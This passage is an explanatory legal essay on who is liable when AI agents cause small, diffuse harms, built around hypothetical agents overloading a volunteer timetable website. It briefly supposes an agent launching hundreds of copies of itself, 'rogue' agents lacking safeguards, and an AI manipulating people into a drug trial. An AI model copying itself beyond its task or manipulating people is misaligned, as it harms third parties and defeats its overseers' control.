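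Evidence of recklessness is good when it shows that the defendant knew about the relevant kind of harm before taking the risk. A general statement that AI agents can cause problems proves very little about the timetable service. An email from the volunteers with a graph of scaffold A's traffic proves much more, and so does an internal message in which an engineer proposes a slower default and a manager refuses. Attempts at concealment, such as the disguised crawlers on Wikimedia's sites, can also be evidence of knowledge.

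Operators will seldom have this kind of evidence from their own experience. In the worked example, an operator would wait 274 years on average to see one harm. The provider could find the pattern within days if victims know whom to tell and the provider records their reports.

If blame depends on awareness, a company that tests its products thoroughly creates evidence against itself, while one that tests nothing can plead ignorance. Wilful blindness covers a company that avoids testing because it suspects the tests would reveal harm. A company that never thought to test could only be charged with negligence.

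A developer may also learn about the danger only after releasing the software. Under the *Model Penal Code*, failing to act is a crime only if the offence covers omissions or the law imposes a duty to act. A developer that keeps distributing the harmful default after learning of the danger is still acting. If it has stopped distributing the software but doesn't send existing users an update, a prosecutor would first have to show that it had a legal duty to send one.

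### What does a company know?

The *Model Penal Code* counts corporations as persons where relevant, but a corporation has no mind apart from its staff's, and the relevant knowledge may be spread among several employees. Suppose that at the firm behind scaffold A, a support worker reads the volunteers' complaints, an engineer knows how often the agents check, and a manager approves each release, but none of them knows enough to see the risk.

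US federal courts generally treat what an employee knows and does in the course of their work as the company's own knowledge and conduct. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court also let the jury add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and the court didn't want companies to escape liability by dividing information among their staff. But in 2010 another appeals court rejected this approach in a case about false claims for government money, because adding up innocent pieces of knowledge doesn't show that anybody had a guilty mind.

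English courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who was personally at fault. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The manslaughter prosecution of the company failed because no one senior enough was guilty, and the court would not combine the failings of several people. Parliament responded with a 2007 Act under which a company can commit manslaughter through gross failures in how its senior managers organised its work.

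Adding up what different employees know is a poor way to prove recklessness, because a person must recognise a risk to consciously disregard it. If nobody at a firm connects complaints with the default setting that causes them, the firm's fault is closer to negligence in handling information. If a support worker forwards the complaints to an engineer, who explains the cause to a manager, the manager knows about the risk and could be reckless in approving the next release with the same default.

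## Is anyone negligent when each share of the harm is tiny?

A firm that isn't reckless may still be negligent. Negligence matters mostly in civil law, where people can sue for compensation if someone's carelessness harms them. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sets out what the victim has to prove. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and breached it. The breach must have caused the harm, and the connection between them must not be too remote. The victim must also have suffered a kind of damage that negligence law covers. The volunteers could prove some of these easily, but duty and damage would be much harder to prove.

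### Duties to strangers

US courts now usually define the duty of care broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and most defendants don't dispute that they owed this duty. But it mainly concerns physical harm. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that for other kinds of harm, the duty of someone who deploys an agent depends on their relationship to the victim. A doctor who uses an agent owes a duty to the patient, and a company whose chatbot advises customers has a duty not to carelessly misinform them. The operators in the timetable example have no such relationship with the volunteers, whom they have never met or paid.

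Choi describes two further limits. A passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, so a traveller who notices that the timetable service is struggling can ignore it. This doesn't protect operators, because their own agents add to the load. People also have no general duty to stop others from doing harm, unless they have custody of those others or have made the danger worse. The developer of scaffold A could use this limit to argue that the operators run the agents. The volunteers would have a good reply, since these agents check so often only because of the default the developer chose.

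### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known test for a breach of duty comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour, carrying flour, with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her lines, and soon all six barges broke away. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away.

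The barge's owner sued, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner was partly at fault for the bargee's absence. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

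B < P × L

For example, suppose a $100 railing would remove a 1 in 50 chance of a $10,000 injury. The railing prevents $200 of expected loss, so it is careless not to install it.

The burden doesn't have to be financial. Hand accepted that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes, and left open whether anyone had to stay aboard at night. But barges were constantly moving in and out of the crowded harbour, so the court held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours.

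Herbosch applies the same test to AI agents. Relying on an imperfect agent can be reasonable if more training or supervision would cost too much relative to the harm it would prevent. A developer isn't negligent merely because a competitor's agent performs better. But as AI improves, an agent that only matches human performance may no longer be good enough.

### Applying the formula to the timetable

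Suppose each agent could store the timetables it fetches and request a new copy only when the old one might be out of date. This would remove 90% of the load. The harm happens every day, so P is 1 and P × L is the loss the precaution prevents.

Setting this up takes $15 worth of an operator's time, and the operator must redo it each year because of software updates. It saves the volunteers 90% of $14.60, or $13.14 a year. The precaution costs more than it saves, so an operator who leaves it out isn't negligent. The developer of scaffold A, however, could spend $20,000 to make storage the default for all 30,000 agents, and is negligent if it doesn't, because the change would save the volunteers $394,200 a year.

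| Precaution | Cost (B) | Loss averted in a year (P × L) | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator sets up storage | $15 | $13.14 | No |
| All 30,000 operators on scaffold A set it up separately | $450,000 | $394,200 | No |
| The developer changes the default | $20,000 | $394,200 | Yes |

The answer therefore depends on whose conduct a court examines. The last two precautions avert the same loss, but the operators would have to spend $450,000 on what the developer can do for $20,000. Even if we add all the operators' shares of the harm together, taking the precaution one agent at a time costs more than it saves, so the small size of each share isn't what excuses them.

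A cheaper precaution would change the result. If the developer added a storage switch that took an operator one minute to find and use, the operator's burden would fall to perhaps 50 cents, and an operator who knew about the switch and left it off would be negligent. Herbosch thinks developers also have a duty to give adequate instructions for using their software reliably. Adding a sentence about storage to the set-up guide would cost almost nothing, but it would avert less harm than a new default because many operators wouldn't read it.

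Like the expected-harm approach, Hand's formula ignores who gains and who loses, so it allows an operator to keep imposing $13.14 of costs on the volunteers to avoid spending $15. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who rejects such cost-benefit tests for physical harm because avoiding harm should have priority over providing benefits. His argument is more persuasive for broken bones than for small sums of money. Hand's formula also tests only how carefully the operator runs the agent, not whether the operator should run it at all.

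### One check, a year of checks or everyone's checks

If a court compared the cost of a single check with the $15 cost of storage, it would never find an operator negligent, however long the agent ran. Like a driver who considers one drive at a time, the court would miss how the costs add up. A court should count all the harm a precaution would prevent over its lifetime. The Carroll Towing decision supports this approach, since the court considered whether an attendant should have been aboard the barge throughout the working day, not whether the attendant could leave for a minute.

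The operator's excuse holds only if the storage lasts less than about 14 months. If it lasted two years instead of one, the same $15 would prevent $26.28 of costs, and leaving out the storage would be negligent.

One operator's $15 buys only $13.14 of the $657,000 a year that storage on all 50,000 agents would save, so counting everyone's checks together should not mean comparing that $15 with the full saving. But other people's conduct can affect how much harm a precaution prevents. In Hand's example, the constant movement of other barges in a harbour makes a barge more likely to break loose.

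The same applies to the outage. In the earlier calculation, with the limit somewhere from 40,001 to 60,000 agents, one agent added $50 to the expected cost of an outage. If the limit really depends on load, cutting that agent's load by 90% averts $45 of this. The precaution now averts $58.14 of expected loss for $15, so leaving it out would be negligent. If about 11,100 other operators had already set up storage, an outage would be impossible and the precaution would again avert only $13.14.

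But few operators could do this calculation. Abungu explains that US juries judge the likelihood of harm from the position of a reasonable person at the time. Someone with a single agent has no reason to know that the service is near its limit. The volunteers could put a warning on their website, but operators may never see it if only their agents visit the page.

### When everyone else does the same

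The developer of scaffold A might argue that other scaffolds check just as often. Choi explains that courts used to expect ordinary care (how people usually behave) but now expect reasonable care (how they should behave). A developer who follows industry standards can therefore still be negligent if the whole industry is careless.

Hand established this point in an earlier case, *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932). Two tugs had lost the barges they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand refused to accept this as an excuse. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Courts still quote that line, as Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* shows.

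Courts are more willing to defer to custom when they judge doctors and lawyers, whose conduct they compare with what others in the profession actually do. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI developers too, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about which are best. Courts could still find obviously unacceptable practices negligent.

Custom is a poor standard for diffuse harms, because the people who set it often don't suffer the harm. A patient who dislikes how one doctor works can sometimes choose another, but the volunteers can't choose whose agents visit their website. In this example, custom might not help the developer, because web programmers have stored results for decades, and Choi notes that a developer can't plead ignorance of a commonly used technique.

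### Causation and remoteness

A negligent defendant is liable only for the harm that the negligence caused. Scaffold A's agents cost the volunteers $438,000 a year. With storage as the default they would still cost $43,800, so the developer's carelessness caused only the other $394,200. The court in Carroll Towing made a similar distinction. The bargee couldn't have stopped the barges from breaking away, because the men from the tug would have ignored him, but he could have prevented the sinking. The owner therefore recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two-thirds of those for the sinking. Courts need other rules to decide who caused an overdetermined outage.

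Someone whose carelessness caused a harm may still not be liable if the connection is too remote. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), which Abungu describes, a railway guard accidentally made a passenger's package fall. The fireworks inside exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen a danger to her. Judge William Andrews argued in dissent that people owe a duty to everyone, and that a jury should decide whether the harm was too remote.

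US states still disagree about whether foreseeability is part of duty or of remoteness. If it is part of duty, a judge decides it and can end the case before a jury hears it.

Courts usually require only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. The volunteers' bills are easy to foresee, since anyone who builds a program that requests web pages knows that somebody has to pay to serve them. Many diffuse harms are just as predictable, because they come from agents doing what people built them to do.

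### Can people foresee what an AI agent will do?

Foreseeability is harder to judge when an agent does something surprising. Suppose an agent on scaffold A launches hundreds of copies of itself to get its answer faster, and they run up a $5,000 bill for the volunteers in one night. The agent's developer never imagined it would do this.

Abungu summarises several arguments from legal scholars who doubt that negligence law can deal with such cases. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own builders can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can predict how a system will cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough.

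Herbosch replies that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. People who deploy agents know that agents make mistakes and can usually tell what kind of damage those mistakes might do. But Herbosch assumes that AI systems are limited to specific tasks, and accepts that the argument may fail for more general ones. Agents that can browse, write code and send messages already fit this assumption less well. Still, an agent may find new ways to do damage without causing a new category of damage. For example, an overloaded server is a familiar harm, whether it is caused by one agent or hundreds of copies.

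In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) also thinks courts should describe the risk in general terms. AI companies know that their systems may pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and release them anyway. If victims had to show that a company could have predicted the particular failure, companies could almost always escape liability. Choi similarly thinks a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for what it does. The developer has a better defence if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

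Abungu goes further and argues that developers chose to make their systems unpredictable. Engineers routinely specify what goes into a component and what should come out, and ignore the rest. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, needn't consider where the beans come from. AI developers specify a goal and let training find a way to reach it, because this produces more capable systems than writing every rule by hand. Abungu therefore thinks developers shouldn't be allowed to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence.

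Critics could object that such complex systems are inherently unpredictable. Abungu answers that developers could use simpler models that people can understand, such as decision trees. This is only partly convincing, because a decision tree can't do most of what people want agents to do. For many products, developers must choose between building an unpredictable agent and not building one at all. The argument is stronger against scaffold developers, who can often limit what an agent does without making it less useful.

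In states such as New York, judges examine the details of a case to decide whether there was a duty. Abungu proposes that, at that stage, these judges treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or pursuit of the wrong goals as foreseeable. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly postponed a heart patient's surgery and the patient died, the family wouldn't have to show that the developer could have predicted that particular error. The developer could still avoid liability by proving to a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

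SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms that occur when others use the models. But the Taskforce's draft defined AI partly by the unpredictable relationship between its inputs and outputs, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. A developer's liability may therefore depend on how broadly a court describes the harm.

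Even if the harm is described broadly, the volunteers would still have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken to show negligence. If a $500 change could have stopped any agent from launching more than ten copies, they would have a strong case. The developer didn't need to predict why an agent would copy itself, only to see that unlimited copying was dangerous and cheap to prevent. But if no affordable precaution would have helped, nobody was negligent, even if everyone knew that agents sometimes do surprising things. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

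Past incidents make it much harder for a company to argue that a harm was unforeseeable. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit alleges that OpenAI already knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. If the nonprofit can prove this, OpenAI will find that argument difficult to make. Even without such proof, jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, as Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*.

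### Purely financial loss

The volunteers' biggest legal problem is that they have lost only money. US courts readily award compensation for injuries, damaged property and the financial losses that follow from them, such as medical bills and lost wages. But they often dismiss claims for financial loss alone. If the agents' traffic physically damaged a $200 disk, the volunteers might recover the price of the disk but not the $394,200 of avoidable running costs.

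Choi gives several reasons for this restriction. Financial losses can spread widely and be hard to measure, so allowing every claim could expose a defendant to almost unlimited liability. Courts also expect people to protect themselves through contracts. Some courts allow claims if they can limit liability to an identifiable group, and professional malpractice and some data breaches are also exceptions.

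These reasons apply well to the travellers in the outage case. Thousands of them might miss trains, meetings or job interviews, and nobody could easily list or measure their losses. But the volunteers are a single identifiable victim with server bills to show a court. They also can't easily protect themselves by contract, since they offer the service free to anyone and don't know who runs the agents. A court that allows limited exceptions would have good reason to allow their claim.

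English courts have also long been reluctant to recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* reports that the UK Taskforce's draft described the negligence analysis as essentially the same for physical and financial loss. That means a court works through the same elements in both cases, but the claimant may find it harder to establish a duty when the loss is only financial.

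The maintainers of curl would have an even weaker claim. Much of their loss is free time and peace of mind, and courts often refuse compensation for distress without a physical injury. Abungu's proposal wouldn't help them or the timetable volunteers, because it covers only personal injury. The developer of scaffold A could therefore be careless by Hand's formula, cause $394,200 of avoidable costs every year and still owe no damages for negligence.

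### Blame for an unnoticed risk

In 1881 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, whom Abungu quotes, wrote that an act is excusable only if the person "neither did nor could, with due care, have foreseen any harm resulting". By this standard, someone who could have foreseen the harm by taking due care has no excuse, even if they never noticed the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether that person deserves blame as well as having to pay for the harm.

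Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan think negligence isn't culpable, because people can't respond to a risk they are unaware of. Gideon Rosen thinks people are to blame for an act done in ignorance only if they are to blame for being ignorant, which usually means they knowingly did something wrong earlier. A developer who knew she ought to test her software's traffic but skipped the test to go home early could be to blame for the harm that followed. If the test had never occurred to her, she might not be.

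George Sher gives an example that makes this view hard to accept. A woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A problem there distracts her and she forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. She never decided to risk the dog's life, yet most people would blame her. Sher thinks people can be responsible for such lapses because the lapses come from their own attitudes and habits of mind.

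H. L. A. Hart proposed a test between these views. He asked first whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal abilities would have taken, and then whether this person, with their own abilities, could have taken them. Someone can deserve blame for not noticing a danger if they were able to pay attention and had a fair opportunity to do so.

Hart's second question helps separate blame from liability. Choi notes that negligence law would expect the same knowledge from an unpaid hobbyist as from a paid expert. If a 15-year-old had written scaffold A as a first project, a court might find the teenager negligent, but it would be harsh to blame someone who had never learned how web traffic works. A firm with experienced network engineers could not use ignorance as an excuse.

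Most operators deserve no blame for failing to notice what their agents cost the volunteers. Nothing prompts them to think about it, and even if they had thought about it, they could reasonably have skipped the $15 precaution under Hand's formula. But an operator who clicked past a message offering to cut the load by 90% for free would be at fault for not reading it, even though a year's inattention would have cost the volunteers only $13.14.

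## Should those who release agents pay even without fault?

If every agent in the timetable example stored the timetables it fetched, no operator or developer would be negligent, but the volunteers would still pay for the remaining 10% of the load. Strict liability could shift that cost, because it makes people pay for harm they caused even if they took proper care. Courts and legislatures already impose it in several kinds of case. Most of their reasons don't apply well to ordinary AI agents, but one economic argument fits the timetable example well.

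### Floods, explosives and tigers

In 1860s England, water from a reservoir on John Rylands's land burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's coal mines nearby. Rylands wasn't at fault, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. The rule covers people who bring something onto their land that would be dangerous if it escaped, if this is a "non-natural" use of the land. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains that "non-natural" mainly means unusually risky. The rule didn't cover an overflowing bathroom that damaged a bookseller's stock two floors below. The harm must also be foreseeable, so a leather company whose chemical polluted Cambridge's water wasn't held liable in 1994.

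The idea behind the rule is that someone who keeps a dangerous thing for their own purposes should bear the loss if it escapes. The timetable agents haven't escaped, since they visit the website to get the bus times their operators want. Requesting a page is also an ordinary activity, more like having a bathroom in an office than keeping a reservoir.

US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, because even a careful blaster will sometimes hurt someone. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care would remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The newer Restatement (Third) requires only that the activity be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical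 harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An agent that checks bus times poses no physical danger, and running agents is becoming common.

Shavell thinks courts should stop requiring that an activity be uncommon before they apply strict liability to it. Suppose one person does something dangerous enough to justify strict liability, and then a thousand neighbours start doing it too. Each person's activity is as dangerous as before and the total harm is far greater, yet the requirement now exempts them all from strict liability. Shavell found no other country with this requirement. His criticism matters for diffuse harms, which often come from common activities. But he would still require that the activity be dangerous, because strict liability can achieve little if careful people do hardly any harm. Even when everyone is careful, 500,000 timetable agents together do substantial harm,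 though one alone does hardly any.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful.

The owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it bites someone, however strong its cage was. The owner of a dog may also be strictly liable after learning that the dog is unusually dangerous. In both cases, the owner chose to keep an animal that acts on its own and that nobody can fully control. AI agents resemble animals in this respect, and a scaffold whose agents are known to launch hundreds of copies of themselves is a bit like a dog known to bite. The timetable agents fit the comparison less well, because each is harmless alone and they become a nuisance only in large numbers.

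French law goes much further and makes people strictly liable for harm done by things under their control. In the leading case, from 1930, a department store's delivery truck hit a girl, and nobody could show that the driver had been careless. But the rule covers physical objects, so it may not cover software.

### Employers and manufacturers

Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, because they direct the work, profit from it and can usually afford to pay. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should likewise treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise companies could escape liability by replacing people with software. Air Canada tried to escape liability after refusing a customer a discount that its chatbot had promised. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost.

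Treating agents as employees is sensible when they make false promises or break into websites. But an employer normally has to pay only if the employee did something legally wrong. A human clerk who looked up bus times a few times a day would have done nothing wrong, and the clerk's employer would owe the volunteers nothing, so this rule wouldn't help them either.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that courts adopted strict liability for defective products in the mid-20th century because victims struggled to prove that manufacturers had been careless. In the US, fully strict liability applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a weak bottle in a batch of sound ones. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that harmful AI outputs usually come from training, so courts tend to treat them as design defects and ask whether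 the developer could reasonably have made the product safer. That is close to asking whether the developer was negligent. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect instead, which would make developers strictly liable for the results.

The old default in scaffold A could count as a design defect. But once the developer has fixed it, the product has no defect, so product liability doesn't cover the cost of the remaining traffic.

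*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that product liability fits best when an AI system works as a limited tool and a defect in it causes the harm. It also argues that strict liability would compensate victims better when nobody can reconstruct what passed between the person and the AI.

### Care and activity

Shavell gave the economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He compared the two rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the costs of accidents and of preventing them. He illustrated the argument's five steps with drivers and pedestrians.

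1. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care doesn't have to pay for accidents.
2. When deciding whether to make another trip, the driver therefore considers only what the trip is worth to them.
3. Even a careful trip carries some risk to pedestrians.
4. Drivers therefore make some trips that are worth less to them than the harm the trips can be expected to do.
5. Under strict liability, drivers pay for that harm. They still take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but they also give up trips that aren't worth the remaining risk.

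Suppose B(x) is the driver's benefit from x trips, minus the cost of taking care, and h is the expected harm of each careful trip. Under negligence, the driver adds trips until another would bring no benefit, so B′(x) = 0. Under strict liability, the driver stops when the benefit of another trip equals its expected harm, so B′(x) = h. The second number of trips is best for drivers and pedestrians taken together.

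The same problem can arise in the timetable example. Storage cuts each agent's cost from 4 cents a day to 0.4 cents, but the number of agents may then grow tenfold.

| | Cost of one agent a day | Cost of 50,000 agents a day | Cost of 500,000 agents a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent stores results | 4 cents | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Every agent stores results | 0.4 cents | $200 | $2,000 |

With 500,000 careful agents, the volunteers lose $2,000 a day again. If no further precaution is worth its cost, nobody is negligent under the Hand formula, and negligence law does not limit the number of agents.

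Suppose 400,000 of the operators each gain 2 cents a day from their agents, after running costs, while the other 100,000 rarely take the bus and gain only 0.1 cents. If there is no charge for running an agent, all of them will do it. If each has to pay the 0.4 cents, the 100,000 will stop. They lose $100 a day in benefits, but the volunteers save $400, for an overall gain of $300. The other 400,000 carry on and pay $1,600 a day, which covers the costs they impose.

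Shavell's 2018 article adds that strict liability encourages precautions that courts can't easily judge. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because an injured person would struggle to prove that the firm should have bought a new one. If the firm had to pay for every accident, it would replace the crane whenever that cost less than the accidents it would prevent. The court would only need to know how much harm the crane did. Likewise, the developer of scaffold A may know a way to combine many agents' requests that no outsider would think to demand.

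The developer could also pay on the operators' behalf. In Shavell's example, strictly liable taxi firms raise their fares to cover accidents, and people take fewer rides. If scaffold A still runs 60% of the agents, its developer would owe $1,200 a day and could add 0.4 cents a day to the price of each agent. Operators who gain less than that would leave. But if the developer charged a flat subscription, those who stayed would have no reason to use their agents less often.

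### Taxes and access fees

Strict liability only works if victims sue, and nobody would sue over the $1.46 a year that a careful agent costs the volunteers. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, shows how a lack of lawsuits weakens operators' incentive to prevent harm. If the volunteers recover their costs from only one operator in 100, each operator expects to pay 0.004 cents a day instead of 0.4, and almost none would stop. Courts could charge the one they sue 100 times the harm, but that would be only $146 a year, still hardly worth a lawsuit.

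A tax or an access fee avoids this problem because nobody has to sue. At 0.4 cents a day for each agent, either one would stop the same 100,000 operators as strict liability. They differ mainly in who gets the money. A fee pays the volunteers, but a tax goes to the government, which may not pass it on.

But in Shavell's model, a flat charge, which depends only on how much people do, gives them no reason to be careful. If an agent without storage also paid 0.4 cents a day, its operator would have no reason to add storage. The volunteers could solve this by charging for each request. Suppose a request costs them 0.1 cents, and an agent makes 40 a day without storage but four with it. Adding storage would then cut the operator's daily fee from 4 cents to 0.4 cents.

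Even a fee per request can't reflect every difference in cost. Wikimedia found that the rarely read pages crawlers fetch cost much more to serve than others. If half the requests cost 0.05 cents and half cost 0.15, a uniform fee of 0.1 cents would be twice the cost of the cheaper requests but two-thirds that of the expensive ones. Shavell concludes that taxes may suit air pollution, where each unit does similar harm and victims can't easily trace it, while liability suits oil spills and crane accidents, where the danger varies and precautions matter more. The timetable traffic is closer to air pollution in this respect.

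Lawmakers can also combine liability with a tax. In Shavell's model, it is best to make people who are sued pay for all the harm they caused, and to use a tax only for the harm that lawsuits don't cover. If lawsuits covered a quarter of the timetable costs on average, the tax on each agent should be 0.3 cents a day.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the activity, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Regulators don't know what an agent is worth to each operator, so a limit on the number of agents might exclude the wrong people. A fee lets operators decide whether an agent is worth running. But billing 500,000 people for fractions of a cent would cost more than it raised, so the volunteers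 would do better to bill scaffold developers in bulk. They would also need a way to recognise agents that don't pay, which is difficult if operators disguise them as human visitors.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Member states must adopt it into national law by that date, but in September only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026).

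A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Union directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. Developers therefore can't escape liability just by saying that they didn't expect what an agent did.

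Several presumptions make these things easier to prove, although defendants can try to rebut them:

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
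- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone harmed by an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works.

Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the last rule, which could make it easier to use in those countries. Lanphear and colleagues question whether the directive allows this change.

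Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Finland doesn't allow this defence. They can't avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a later software update they controlled, or from their own failure to provide a necessary safety update. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software.

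The directive won't help the timetable volunteers, because it covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. Only individuals can claim, so an association that runs a website can't. The directive also excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even in part. The stated reason for the data rule is to avoid too many lawsuits. Purely financial loss isn't grounds for a claim by itself, so if a bank's agent loses a customer's money, the customer needs some other basis for a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

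The directive can still cover some diffuse harms. Suppose a defective update makes a commercial agent delete 100,000 people's family photos, and each person pays $20 to recover them. The manufacturer could owe $2 million, although each person would need a practical way to claim their $20. The directive is therefore much more useful when one manufacturer harms many people than when many operators each cost a charity a little money.

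In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault caused their harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament debated the subject again in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough.

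### Punitive damages and insurance

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for much greater dangers than an overloaded website. Weil wants US courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or keeping a tiger. Developers don't fully understand what their systems can do, so even the best current precautions may not be enough. A court applying negligence law might ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the system at all.

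Some harms would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. If 100,000 deaths would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent a million. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for having risked a much worse disaster by using the system.

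This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose no one can get insurance for more than $10 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge up to $10 trillion in total. With 10, they could charge only $100 billion, which is too little to make companies account for a larger catastrophe.

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Weil, describes a requirement that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance can pay victims even if the company goes bankrupt, and it can also encourage precautions. Suppose the developer of scaffold A is strictly liable for the $1,000,000 outage, which has a 10% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $100,000, so an insurer might charge $120,000.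 If the developer spends $10,000 on a traffic limit that cuts the chance to 2%, the premium might fall to $24,000, saving the developer $86,000 overall. But if the insurer can't tell whether the limit works, it may not lower the premium.

Insurance is less useful for the daily 0.4 cents. That cost is certain, so the insurer would have to collect all of it in premiums, plus its own expenses.

Weil accepts that liability works poorly for structural harms and long chains of causes, so his proposal is more convincing for one very dangerous system than for 500,000 nearly harmless agents. Critics also dispute how much tort law can do about the most advanced AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think it should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place, and Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

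### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability could become open-ended if it covered every loss one person causes another. An agent that finds a cheaper flight takes a sale from another airline, but nobody should have to compensate that airline. Negligence law avoids such results partly by requiring fault, and the EU directive by requiring a defect and certain types of damage. A rule for timetable agents would need some other limit, such as covering only the direct cost of using someone's servers. Legislatures can also cap total liability, as the US has done for nuclear accidents since 1957. Weil opposes a cap for AI because it would weaken companies' reasons to prevent the worst accidents.

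Another problem with making operators pay for ordinary visits is that the volunteers invited the public to use their website for free. An access fee handles this better than a lawsuit because the volunteers can announce in advance how much automated traffic they will accept and at what price.

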